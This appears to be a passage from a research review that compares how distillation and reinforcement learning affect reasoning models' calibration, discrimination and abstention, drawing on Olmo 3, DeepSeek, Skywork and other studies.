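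The Olmo 3 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, allow comparisons between stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the institute built its Think models, which reason at length. In the supervised stage (SFT), the models imitated about 2.3 million examples, most of them with traces from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model. In the next stage, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), they learned from 200,000 prompts, each paired with a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. Only the last stage, RL on about 105,000 prompts, used the models' own attempts.

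The institute also makes Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public versions of these after SFT, after DPO and after RL, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. The two families are not equally useful for this question, as their AIME 2024 scores show:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 69.6% | 74.6% | 71.6% |
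| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 73.5% | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 6.7% | 23.5% | 44.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 12.7% | 35.2% | 67.8% |

Imitation had already made the Think models strong, so later training changes their accuracy little, and comparisons between their stages involve models of nearly equal capability. The Instruct models improve so much that a change in self-knowledge could easily result from greater competence. The institute later extended RL on the 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, which raised its AIME 2024 score to 80.6%. Researchers can also use that version to test whether more RL produces more self-knowledge.

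A change between the SFT and final versions could still come from DPO, which trains the model to prefer one answer over another but uses none of the model's own text. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter development model, further training to imitate Qwen3-32B's answers lowered the average score on a set of tests from 70.3 to 64.5. Using the same answers as the preferred ones in DPO instead raised the score to 72.9. If learning from contrast can affect ability so differently from imitation, it could affect self-knowledge too.

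The team also trained a version that went straight from SFT to RL. The average was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RL added and 74.1 with both. A self-knowledge test on these four versions could separate the effect of DPO from that of RL, although all four began with distillation.

### What else could produce a difference

A difference between two models may predate their reasoning training. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied prompts on which a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, depending on its reasoning. In DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, the first few sentences of reasoning usually settled the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, an RL-trained model from OpenAI, the outcome emerged more gradually. The two models also differ in architecture and size, and OpenAI trained its model to reason about written safety policies, so the more gradual deliberation may not be due to RL.

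Even if two models share a base, the base may already have learned from other models' reasoning. The Allen Institute included reasoning traces and instructions in the last part of Olmo 3's pretraining, so an RL-only model built on that base has also learned from them. In a test run, adding this data raised the average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. To avoid this problem, DeepSeek applied RL in a separate experiment to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter model, by contrast, started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which another company had already post-trained.

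Distillation can also add knowledge along with reasoning. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tested this by training their own distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They used a strong teacher, QwQ-32B, but kept only questions that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, so the teacher's answers should have added little new knowledge. The student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but given enough attempts, it solved no more questions than the base model. By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled version of the same base model solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME questions at least once in 256 attempts, against 56.7% for the base.

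Kim and colleagues conclude that comparing RL with distillation from a strong teacher is "apples-to-oranges", because RL can use only the model's existing resources. This matters for self-knowledge because new knowledge from the teacher changes which questions a model gets wrong, and so how hard its errors are to spot. It also makes the bluffing problem described above more likely.

Habits can also pass from teacher to student. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from the distilled Llama model's reasoning about a request for help with identity theft and had both this model and DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model continue from them. Both models complied almost every time after an opening that began "I'm trying to figure out how" and refused almost every time after one that began "someone is asking me how". The researchers suggest that both may have inherited these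 associations from DeepSeek-R1. If so, students may also inherit habits of expressing confidence, and two students of one teacher may predict each other well. That would make it harder to interpret tests that compare a model's forecasts about itself with another model's forecasts about it.

The amount of training is hard to equate because the two methods use different units. DeepSeek's distilled models went through 800,000 samples two or three times, or about 2 million readings. Its 32-billion-parameter RL-only model made 512 attempts per step, or over 5 million in 10,000 steps. Researchers could match the number of examples, tokens or weight updates, or the computing time, but matching one will usually leave the others unequal.

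The training subjects also differ. The distilled models trained on factual questions and writing as well as mathematics, while the RL-only model trained on mathematics, programming and science. If the distilled models abstained more sensibly on factual questions, this might be because they had trained on such questions. Some training data concerns the model itself, such as the "self-cognition" samples in DeepSeek's data and the 290 prompts about the model's identity in Olmo 3's supervised stage. A model can learn the right answers to questions about its name or developer from such examples without learning anything from its own behaviour.

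An RL stage may include several kinds of feedback. In Olmo 3, a program checked mathematics answers, but Qwen3-32B scored the model's replies in general conversation. Training on those scores favors replies that Qwen3-32B rates highly, and the ratings may not depend on whether the replies are correct. DeepSeek-R1 went through two rounds of supervised training and two rounds of RL, so a result for that model is weak evidence about either method alone.

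Finally, an effect may exist in large models but not in small ones, so larger models might still differ even if a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models does not. DeepSeek's early attempts to apply RL to a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one produced no meaningful gains on the AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Self-knowledge may also require a certain model size, and size matters for own-text recognition, as a later section explains.

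### Three ways to match capability

The simplest way to compare the models is to choose ones with equal overall accuracy. A researcher who controls the training can also equalize accuracy by stopping the faster method early. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a form of on-policy distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B from 10% to above 41% on AIME 2024 within 150 updates, while GRPO reached about 35% after 240. An earlier checkpoint of the distilled model would match the GRPO model at about 35%, but would have had much less training.

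How closely the models match also depends on the test. DeepSeek's two 32-billion-parameter models are less than 3 points apart on MATH-500 but more than 25 apart on AIME 2024. MATH-500 is easier, and both models get nearly everything right on it, which hides the difference between them.

Equal averages can mislead even on a single test. Kim and colleagues use a three-question example to show that a model with higher average accuracy may solve fewer questions when it has many attempts. A similar example shows the problem for self-knowledge. Suppose two models answer each question many times, and each states its exact chance of success as its confidence:

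| | Success rate on question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

Each model's confidence exactly matches its success rate, so both have an ECE of 0. Most of Model A's wrong answers are on question 3, where its confidence is 0, while Model B has the same confidence on every question. Their AUROCs differ only because their successes are distributed differently across the questions.

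RL tends to produce a pattern like Model A's. Kim and colleagues sorted training questions by how often the 1.5-billion-parameter base model had solved them in 256 attempts. After RL, accuracy rose by 36.6 percentage points on questions the base model had solved 65 to 128 times, but only about half a point on those it had solved four times or fewer. DeepSeek's distilled version of the same base improved on questions at every difficulty level. At equal average accuracy, an RL-trained model might therefore get a higher AUROC than a distilled one without having a better self-model.

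Matching accuracy question by question removes this problem. Researchers sample many attempts from both models, keep the questions on which the success rates are close, and compare self-knowledge on those. But a few attempts give a poor estimate of a success rate. With eight attempts, a model whose true rate is 50% will score 25% or less, or 75% or more, about 29% of the time. If one model is weaker overall, the matched questions will include many on which it was lucky, and its low confidence there will look mistaken even though it was justified. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing the questions with one set of attempts and scoring self-knowledge on another.

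Larger samples also help, but they cannot settle every case. Kim and colleagues calculate that if all 256 attempts at a question fail, the true success rate is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. The matched questions may still be unusual, because matching excludes those on which the effects of the two training methods differed most, and self-knowledge may also differ most on those questions.

Statistical adjustment keeps all the models and questions and estimates what the difference would be at equal accuracy. In its simplest form, for a set of models indexed by *i*:

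$$S_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + \tau T_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *S* is the self-knowledge score, *A* is accuracy, and *T* is 1 for an RL-trained model and 0 for a distilled one. The difference that remains after allowing for accuracy is τ, and ε covers everything else. The first hypothesis predicts that τ is above zero, and the second predicts that it is about zero.

The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the two groups overlap in accuracy. DeepSeek's RL-only models scored 22.3% at 7 billion parameters and 47.0% at 32 billion on AIME 2024, while its distilled Qwen models of those sizes scored 55.5% and 72.6%. Without overlap at a given size, the formula has to extend a straight line beyond the data. The distilled Qwen model closest in accuracy to the 7-billion-parameter RL model has 1.5 billion parameters and scored 28.9%. Matching on accuracy would therefore pair a large model with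 a small one, and any effect of size on self-knowledge would look like an effect of RL.

The comparison also has fewer independent cases than models. DeepSeek trained its six distilled models on the same data, so a quirk in that data could affect all six. They are much weaker evidence about distillation in general than six models distilled from different teachers would be.

### A nearly ideal pair

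Kim and colleagues produced a pair of models that avoids most of these problems. One is a public RL-only model that another team had made from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using a variant of GRPO on questions from the MATH training set. Kim and colleagues collected correct answers that this model gave to the training questions and used them to fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base. They also fine-tuned both the base and the RL model on their own correct answers:

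| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Base after RL | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| Base trained on the RL model's answers | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| Base trained on its own correct answers | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| RL model trained on its own correct answers | 84.4% | 74.4% |

The RL model and its student differ by 0.6 points on the test, or three questions in 500. This gap is negligible, since Kim and colleagues report a score of 74.2% for the same RL model in another table. Both models started from the same weights and trained on nearly the same questions, and no stronger teacher supplied new knowledge. The main difference is that the RL model learned from the results of its own attempts, while the student imitated a selection of finished answers. If the RL model had clearly better self-knowledge, a difference in competence would be unlikely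 to explain it.

The other rows could help narrow down the cause. The RL model that was then trained to imitate its own correct answers also has matching test accuracy, so it could show whether a later round of supervised training erases any benefit from RL. The base model that trained on its own correct answers learned from its own samples, filtered for correctness, but its training did not contrast them with wrong answers. Its test accuracy is 11 points lower, so it is not a useful comparison.

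A null result would be harder to interpret. The RL model was trained from the same base model as the student, so its answers are probably much closer to what the student would have written than DeepSeek-R1's traces are. It also has few facts that the student lacks. Schulman's argument about bluffing and Ortega and colleagues' argument about hidden information both depend on a teacher that has information its student lacks, so neither gives much reason to expect harm here. Comparing the two models therefore tests whether a model benefits from its own attempts and feedback, but it is a poor test of whether imitating a teacher with more information does harm. The student may also copy whatever caution or confidence RL gave its teacher's writing.

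Kim and colleagues measured only how well this pair of models solves problems. To test self-knowledge, researchers could first check that the two models' success rates match on each of the 500 test questions, then ask each model for its confidence on those questions. They could also check whether each model's confidence predicts its own successes better than the other's, which would separate self-knowledge from a general sense of which questions are hard. With one answer per question and an AUROC of around 0.75, the two AUROCs would need to differ by about 0.06 for the difference to be clearly larger than chance variation.

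The comparison must use test questions, because the models' scores do not always match on questions they have trained on. When Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-3B, the RL model and its student scored 63.6% and 64.5% on the test questions, but 67.9% and 73.6% on the training questions. The student had probably memorised some of the training answers, and confidence in a memorised answer does not show that a model knows how well it can solve a new problem.

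## Stated confidence in released distilled and RL-trained models

Further RL on a distilled model usually brings its stated confidence closer to its accuracy. But where accuracy stays about the same, the model's confidence is hardly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than it was before the RL. We see this pattern in the results of Zeng and colleagues when we compare models at matched accuracy, which they did not do. The exceptions are competition mathematics and logic puzzles, where the RL-trained models' confidence does seem to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better.

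### Instruct, distilled and RL-trained models

Zeng and colleagues compared eight models:

| Training | 14 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters | DeepSeek's large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Distilled | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | none |
| RL-trained | DeepCoder-14B | Skywork-OR1-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |

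The instruct models had supervised training and general RL, mainly for alignment, but no training in long reasoning. DeepCoder and Skywork each started from one of the two distilled models and had further RL, DeepCoder on programming and Skywork on mathematics, so each can be compared with the distilled model it came from.

The models answered six sets of questions. Four require reasoning: the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, 1,500 questions from SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate disciplines), and 150 logic puzzles from LiveBench. The models attempted each AIME problem and logic puzzle five times. The other two sets, SimpleQA and FreshQA, consist of factual questions.

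The main prompt told a model to reason step by step and give its best guess with a confidence from 0% to 100%. A second prompt asked for a probability from 0 to 1. A third, called self-reflection, had the model solve the problem, then showed it the problem and its solution again and asked it to rate its confidence. The sample output in every prompt that asked for confidence showed 80% or 0.8, which may have pulled the models' answers towards that figure.

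With the main prompt, the calibration errors (ECE) were:

| Questions | 14B instruct | 14B distilled | 14B RL | 32B instruct | 32B distilled | 32B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.222 | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| GPQA | 0.469 | 0.244 | 0.225 | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.514 | 0.386 | 0.378 | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.298 |
| LiveBench | 0.540 | 0.265 | 0.222 | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 |
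| SimpleQA | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| FreshQA | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.514 | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |

On the four reasoning sets, ECE falls with distillation and falls again with RL, at both model sizes. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a "progressive, laddered" improvement. On the factual sets, distillation raises ECE and RL partly reverses the increase.

Most of the first step on the ladder is the arithmetic effect described earlier: accuracy rises while confidence stays put. We can check this without the raw data. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between a model's overall confidence and its overall accuracy, so:

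$$\text{mean confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE}$$

Average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE when a model is overconfident in every bin. That is plausible for most of these results, so the sum is a reasonable estimate of average confidence as well as a ceiling on it. On GPQA, the 32B instruct model got 39.4% right with an ECE of 0.411, which puts the ceiling at 80.5%. The distilled model got 62.6% right with an ECE of 0.217, for a ceiling of 84.3%. The distilled model was probably no less confident than the instruct model, since its accuracy was 23 points higher and its ECE was only 19 points lower. At 14B, the rise in accuracy was 75% to 89% of the fall in ECE on each of the four sets.

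Discrimination, measured by AUROC, rose from 0.603 to 0.798 on GPQA between the 32B instruct and distilled models, and from 0.556, little better than chance, to 0.777 on LiveBench. Neither arithmetic nor a general change in confidence can produce such gains. But the distilled models are also much more accurate, so the gains fit the competence hypothesis well.

Zeng and colleagues also found that distillation often lowered a second measure of how well low confidence picks out errors, the area under a precision-recall curve for wrong answers. This fall is no evidence of harm, though they suggest that the remaining errors had become harder to separate from correct answers. The chance level of this measure is the share of answers that are wrong. On the AIME, the 32B instruct model scored 0.959 when 90% of its answers were wrong, and the distilled model scored 0.753 when 34% were, so the distilled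 model was much further above chance.

The factual results do contain one sign of harm. Zeng and colleagues separately analyzed the factual questions that every 32B model had attempted, which matters because the reasoning models decline far fewer questions than the instruct models. On these shared questions, the instruct, distilled and RL-trained models had nearly the same accuracy (17.4%, 17.5% and 17.1%), but their ECEs were 0.591, 0.640 and 0.600. Distillation seems to have added about five points of unjustified confidence, and RL to have removed most of it. Schulman's argument about bluffing predicts that distillation would cause such an increase on factual questions. At 14B, distillation raised the ECE from 0.598 to 0.692, and RL lowered it only to 0.684.

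### The same results at matched accuracy

Both RL-trained models stayed within 2.3 percentage points of their distilled parents on four of the six sets. Each cell below gives the distilled model's figure and then the RL-trained model's:

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Ceiling on mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 32B | 62.6% → 63.6% | 0.217 → 0.174 | 84.3% → 81.0% | 0.798 → 0.790 |
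| GPQA, 14B | 54.0% → 56.1% | 0.244 → 0.225 | 78.4% → 78.6% | 0.737 → 0.779 |
| SuperGPQA, 32B | 48.1% → 50.4% | 0.352 → 0.298 | 83.3% → 80.2% | 0.659 → 0.665 |
| SuperGPQA, 14B | 40.7% → 41.4% | 0.386 → 0.378 | 79.3% → 79.2% | 0.633 → 0.627 |
| SimpleQA, 32B | 7.3% → 6.8% | 0.702 → 0.624 | 77.5% → 69.2% | 0.611 → 0.615 |
| SimpleQA, 14B | 5.7% → 5.3% | 0.719 → 0.705 | 77.6% → 75.8% | 0.613 → 0.632 |
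| FreshQA, 32B | 36.3% → 36.2% | 0.483 → 0.442 | 84.6% → 80.4% | 0.769 → 0.789 |
| FreshQA, 14B | 32.2% → 32.7% | 0.523 → 0.514 | 84.5% → 84.1% | 0.754 → 0.738 |

ECE fell in all eight comparisons. AUROC rose in five and fell in three, and the average change was a gain of 0.008.

Skywork's better calibration seems to come mostly from lower confidence. On GPQA its ECE is 4.3 points below its parent's. Accuracy accounts for 1.0 of those points, and the other 3.3 match the fall in the ceiling. Subtracting three points from every confidence the distilled model states would produce most of this improvement.

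DeepCoder's confidence barely changed. Its ECE on GPQA fell by 1.9 points while its accuracy rose by 2.1, so the rise in accuracy accounts for the whole improvement in ECE. If RL on checkable answers reliably lowered models' confidence, DeepCoder's should have fallen at least slightly. The difference may come from the training subject, the amount of RL, model size or something particular to either team's procedure, and two models are too few to tell which.

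Lower confidence can still reflect something a model has learned about itself. Skywork's ceiling fell by about three points on GPQA and SuperGPQA, four on FreshQA and eight on SimpleQA, where the model is nearly always wrong. The largest drop was therefore where it was most warranted, but a general tendency to state lower confidence about obscure facts would give the same result. Skywork also still overstates its chances on SimpleQA by about 62 points.

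GPQA and SuperGPQA could both have missed a modest gain in discrimination from RL. GPQA has only 198 questions, so an AUROC of this size has a standard error of about 0.03, and the gain of 0.042 at 14B is well within chance. With SuperGPQA's 1,500 questions, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.02, and a true gain much above 0.05 is unlikely at either size. But all eight models discriminate poorly on SuperGPQA, with AUROCs between 0.597 and 0.665, including DeepSeek-R1, which is far more accurate than the rest. SuperGPQA may therefore not be sensitive to differences in self-knowledge, as GPQA is.

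Even the improvement in calibration depends on the prompt. With the self-reflection prompt, the distilled 14B model has a lower ECE than DeepCoder on all four reasoning sets (0.199 against 0.227 on LiveBench, for example), and the distilled 32B model has a lower ECE than Skywork on GPQA (0.189 against 0.208). These results contradict Zeng and colleagues' claim that RL-trained models have the best calibration on reasoning sets whichever prompt is used. The self-reflection prompt gives the model the finished solution to judge. If RL had given these models better knowledge of their own ability, there is no obvious reason for the benefit to disappear with this prompt.

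### Competition mathematics and logic puzzles

The two remaining sets look more favourable to RL:

| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME AUROC | LiveBench accuracy | LiveBench AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 14B | 46.7% | 0.847 | 58.7% | 0.766 |
| DeepCoder-14B (RL) | 57.7% | 0.873 | 62.7% | 0.797 |
| Distilled 32B | 65.7% | 0.813 | 73.3% | 0.777 |
| Skywork-32B (RL) | 51.3% | 0.928 | 84.7% | 0.876 |
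| DeepSeek-R1 (RL) | 68.0% | 0.942 | 89.3% | 0.908 |

All three RL-trained models have a higher AUROC than both distilled models on both sets. On LiveBench, greater accuracy could explain most of this, although DeepCoder is slightly ahead of the distilled 32B model despite being 11 points less accurate. On the AIME, competence alone does not explain the differences in self-knowledge. Skywork is 14 points less accurate than its distilled parent but has a much higher AUROC. DeepSeek-R1 and the distilled 32B model differ by only 2.3 points in accuracy, but their AUROCs are 0.942 and 0.813.

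This evidence has several limits. The AIME results come from 60 problems, with five attempts at each. If all 300 attempts were independent, Skywork's lead over its parent would be about four standard errors. But attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, and if five attempts carry no more information than one, the lead is under two standard errors. The ranking of the five models is also weaker evidence than it looks, since three particular models would take the top three places by chance one time in ten. DeepSeek-R1 is also far larger than its student and went through supervised training as well as RL.

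Skywork's drop in accuracy is puzzling, because RL on mathematics should not make a model worse at mathematics. Zeng and colleagues do not explain the drop, and its cause could also affect the AUROC. If some of Skywork's extra failures were attempts that had visibly gone wrong, the model could easily have given them low confidence. This would raise its AUROC without showing better judgement on ordinary errors.

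Still, a real effect would make sense here. The model has to work out each AIME answer, a whole number, without multiple-choice options, and its attempt may run to thousands of tokens. RL rewards a model based on the outcomes of such attempts. On a factual question, the model has much less of its own work to judge.

### Confidence that depends on the written reasoning

Yoon and colleagues instead asked whether reasoning models of any kind state their confidence more accurately than models that do not reason at length. They tested six reasoning models from four families, all with about 32 billion parameters, against their non-reasoning counterparts. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets: TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which test general knowledge, and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two multiple-choice benchmarks, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. Both the first version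 of the paper and the conference version report that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

In the three exceptions, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues call this advantage unearned because these models tended to state 95% confidence when their result was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they had to pick the nearest one. But a result that matches none of the options is evidence of a mistake, so it is sensible for a model to lower its confidence. The count also slightly favors the reasoning models because, for the multiple-choice sets, it relies on AUROC and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, the distilled Qwen model's ECE was 0.105, slightly worse than the instruct model's 0.094.

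More seriously, the first version gives identical figures, to three decimal places, for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode on all six sets. Two different models would hardly match that closely by chance, so at least one row must be wrong.

Neither error affects the most useful comparison, between DeepSeek's distilled 32B model and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on general knowledge. Long reasoning barely changes accuracy on such questions, so the two models had nearly the same accuracy on TriviaQA (72.7% and 71.8%), but the distilled model's ECE was 0.042 and the instruct model's was 0.129. The instruct model gave a confidence of 85% or 95% for more than 80% of its answers, while the distilled model used a wider range. A model with no reasoning RL can therefore be well calibrated on an easy enough set of questions.

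To find the source of the improvement, Yoon and colleagues edited the distilled model's reasoning and asked it for an answer and a confidence again. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, either remove phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" or remove every detour, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. In a third version they cut the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. The results on TriviaQA were:

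| Reasoning the model saw | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without uncertain phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking made calibration as bad as it was with no reasoning, but did not reduce accuracy. The result was the same on NonambigQA, where ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.341. The model's confidence seems to depend heavily on what it has just written. A trace that considers Solon and Pericles before settling on Cleisthenes leads to a different stated confidence from one that names Cleisthenes at once.

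Explicit reasoning about confidence mattered much less. Yoon and colleagues found the distilled model reasoning about its own confidence in only four of the 100 traces they read, and had to insert an opening sentence to make it do so more often.

Removing the uncertain phrases made calibration worse but improved discrimination. The model then stated confidence levels of almost only 65% and 95%, and Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to this use of two levels. Having fewer levels can't be the whole reason, because merging two levels raises the AUROC only if answers at the lower level were right more often than answers at the higher one. Some of the original's finer distinctions must therefore have been in the wrong order, so the hedging lowered the model's confidence, but not always on the answers more likely to be wrong.

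A model may not need reasoning training to state its confidence more accurately. Yoon and colleagues showed three non-reasoning models three examples of the distilled model's traces and asked them to think in the same way. On TriviaQA, GLM-4-32B's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, with little change in accuracy. The size of the improvement depends on the baseline, which used a two-turn prompt that suited these models badly. Against the ordinary one-turn prompt, GLM-4's AUROC still rose from 0.675 to 0.796, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's rose only from 0.769 to 0.784 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.720 to 0.696 on NonambigQA.

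These experiments may explain why the differences at matched accuracy are small. Distillation teaches a student to write traces full of checks and alternatives. If those traces supply most of the information behind stated confidence, the student has that information before any RL. RL could then add to it only by changing the traces or how the model reads them.

They also weaken the link between stated confidence and self-knowledge in the strict sense of privileged access. An outside reader could notice the same hesitation in the trace. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that trace length predicts whether an answer is right about as well as stated confidence does, though the two are partly complementary. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that on science questions, longer traces went with both lower accuracy and lower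 stated confidence. A model that became less confident as its trace grew longer would therefore achieve a fairly good AUROC without any privileged access to itself.

### Why two studies of the same pair differ

Yoon and colleagues also tested Skywork and its distilled parent, so their results provide a second measurement of what RL adds. The distilled model's figure again comes first:

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
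|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.7% → 73.8% | 0.042 → 0.052 | 0.782 → 0.795 |
| NonambigQA | 49.1% → 47.0% | 0.195 → 0.219 | 0.749 → 0.759 |
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | 59.2% → 64.2% | 0.115 → 0.088 | 0.677 → 0.647 |
| SuperGPQA, other subjects | 40.1% → 42.8% | 0.245 → 0.186 | 0.537 → 0.593 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 78.5% → 82.0% | 0.105 → 0.086 | 0.842 → 0.824 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 64.6% → 66.8% | 0.039 → 0.030 | 0.654 → 0.679 |

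The two studies agree well on discrimination, with AUROC rising by an average of 0.009 here and 0.008 in the matched comparisons above. They also agree on calibration for SuperGPQA, where ECE fell by 0.059 on the non-mathematical questions and by 0.054 in Zeng and colleagues' sample of all subjects.

The AIME result does not recur on the two multiple-choice mathematics sets. Skywork's AUROC fell slightly on both, even though its RL was in mathematics, but either fall could be due to chance. Yoon and colleagues also cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, while Zeng and colleagues allowed 32,000. These tests could therefore miss a benefit confined to long, open-ended problems, but there is no good reason to expect the AIME result to hold for mathematics in general.

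The studies disagree on factual questions. RL lowered ECE on SimpleQA and FreshQA but slightly raised it on TriviaQA and NonambigQA. The increases, 0.010 and 0.024, are about as large as the standard deviations Yoon and colleagues found when they resampled the questions for the distilled model (0.014 and 0.021). On NonambigQA, Skywork was also 2.1 points less accurate, which would account for nearly all of the increase if its confidence stayed the same.

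Question difficulty also affects ECE, so the same change in a model can improve it on a hard set and worsen it on an easy one. The distilled model rarely states a confidence below 55%. This does little harm to its calibration on TriviaQA, where it gets 73% right. On SimpleQA, where it gets 7% right, a model that never went below 55% would have an ECE of at least 0.48, and any general reduction in confidence would help. The same reduction on TriviaQA could turn good calibration into underconfidence.

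The largest difference between the studies is probably how they asked for confidence. Zeng and colleagues asked for a number, and Yoon and colleagues offered ten named classes with their ranges. The second team also tried other formats on TriviaQA, comparing Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the distilled model:

| Format | ECE, instruct → distilled | AUROC, instruct → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named classes with ranges | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
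| Ten names without ranges | 0.099 → 0.059 | 0.756 → 0.762 |
| A probability | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 |

Distillation seems to improve calibration a lot and discrimination hardly at all when the model states its confidence in named classes, and to do the opposite when it states a plain probability. Switching the distilled model from classes to a probability raises its ECE by 0.142, nearly twice the largest change from RL in the eight matched comparisons. Yoon and colleagues did not repeat this test with Skywork, so RL might still improve discrimination more in one format than in another.

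Smaller choices of method also matter. Yoon and colleagues normally had each model write its most probable token at every step, while Zeng and colleagues sampled tokens at a moderate temperature. When Yoon and colleagues sampled from the distilled model in the same way, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.070 and its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.767, just below the instruct model's. Yoon and colleagues also had both Skywork and its parent reason about their confidence before stating it, which Zeng and colleagues did not.

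A change of a few hundredths in ECE between a distilled model and its RL-trained descendant is therefore very weak evidence about self-knowledge. Xi and colleagues cite a comparison of 80 models in which calibration and discrimination had almost no rank correlation, so a model's ECE does not even roughly predict its AUROC.

### Newer models

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained by RL on checkable answers as systematically overconfident. This is consistent with the small improvements above. Skywork's ECE of 0.624 on SimpleQA must reflect severe overconfidence, and its distilled parent is even worse. RL with a plain right-or-wrong reward may remove some of the overconfidence a student acquired in distillation but leave most of it.

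*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* adds that when models write their confidence as text, they use only a handful of distinct values. The AUROC treats answers with the same value as ties, even if the model's activations distinguish them. If RL improved a model's internal sense of which answers were wrong, but the model kept writing 85% or 95%, tests of stated confidence would largely miss the improvement.

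Xi and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on factual questions and found an ECE of 0.178 on one group of questions and 0.542 on a second group, which was less similar to the sets used in their training experiments. Qwen3-14B is one of the small Qwen3 models trained with on-policy distillation instead of RL, although they present reasoning models as products of RL. Its severe overconfidence on the second group suggests that practice on its own samples doesn't by itself make a model's stated confidence reliable on unfamiliar facts. We can't tell whether on-policy distillation helped without comparing the model to a version from before that stage.

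Xi and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Kumaran that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The finding holds for reasoning models too. On this reading, a stated confidence of 90% reflects the model's decision to commit to an answer more than its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. A training method could then change how readily a model commits, and therefore its ECE, without teaching the model anything about when it is wrong.

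## Abstention and factual errors under three training pipelines

A model that knows the limits of its knowledge should decline some questions. The calibration results for the factual sets, SimpleQA and FreshQA, cannot show this because they cover only the questions a model attempted. Zeng and colleagues counted the unattempted ones separately, out of about 4,900 questions in the two sets:

| Size | Instruct | Distilled | RL-trained |
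|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek's large models | 480 | none | 81 |

The 32B instruct model declined about half of the questions, and the distilled model declined fewer than 2%. Further RL did not restore abstention at either size.

The instruct models mostly declined questions that the reasoning models got wrong when they attempted them. The distilled 32B model got 3.7% right on questions the instruct model had declined, compared with 17.5% on questions both attempted. Its roughly 2,400 extra attempts produced about 90 right answers and more than 2,300 wrong ones. This would be a small improvement on a benchmark that counts only right answers, but a net loss of more than 2,200 points on one that also subtracts a point for each wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the questions DeepSeek-V3 had declined,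 but still got only 11.4% right.

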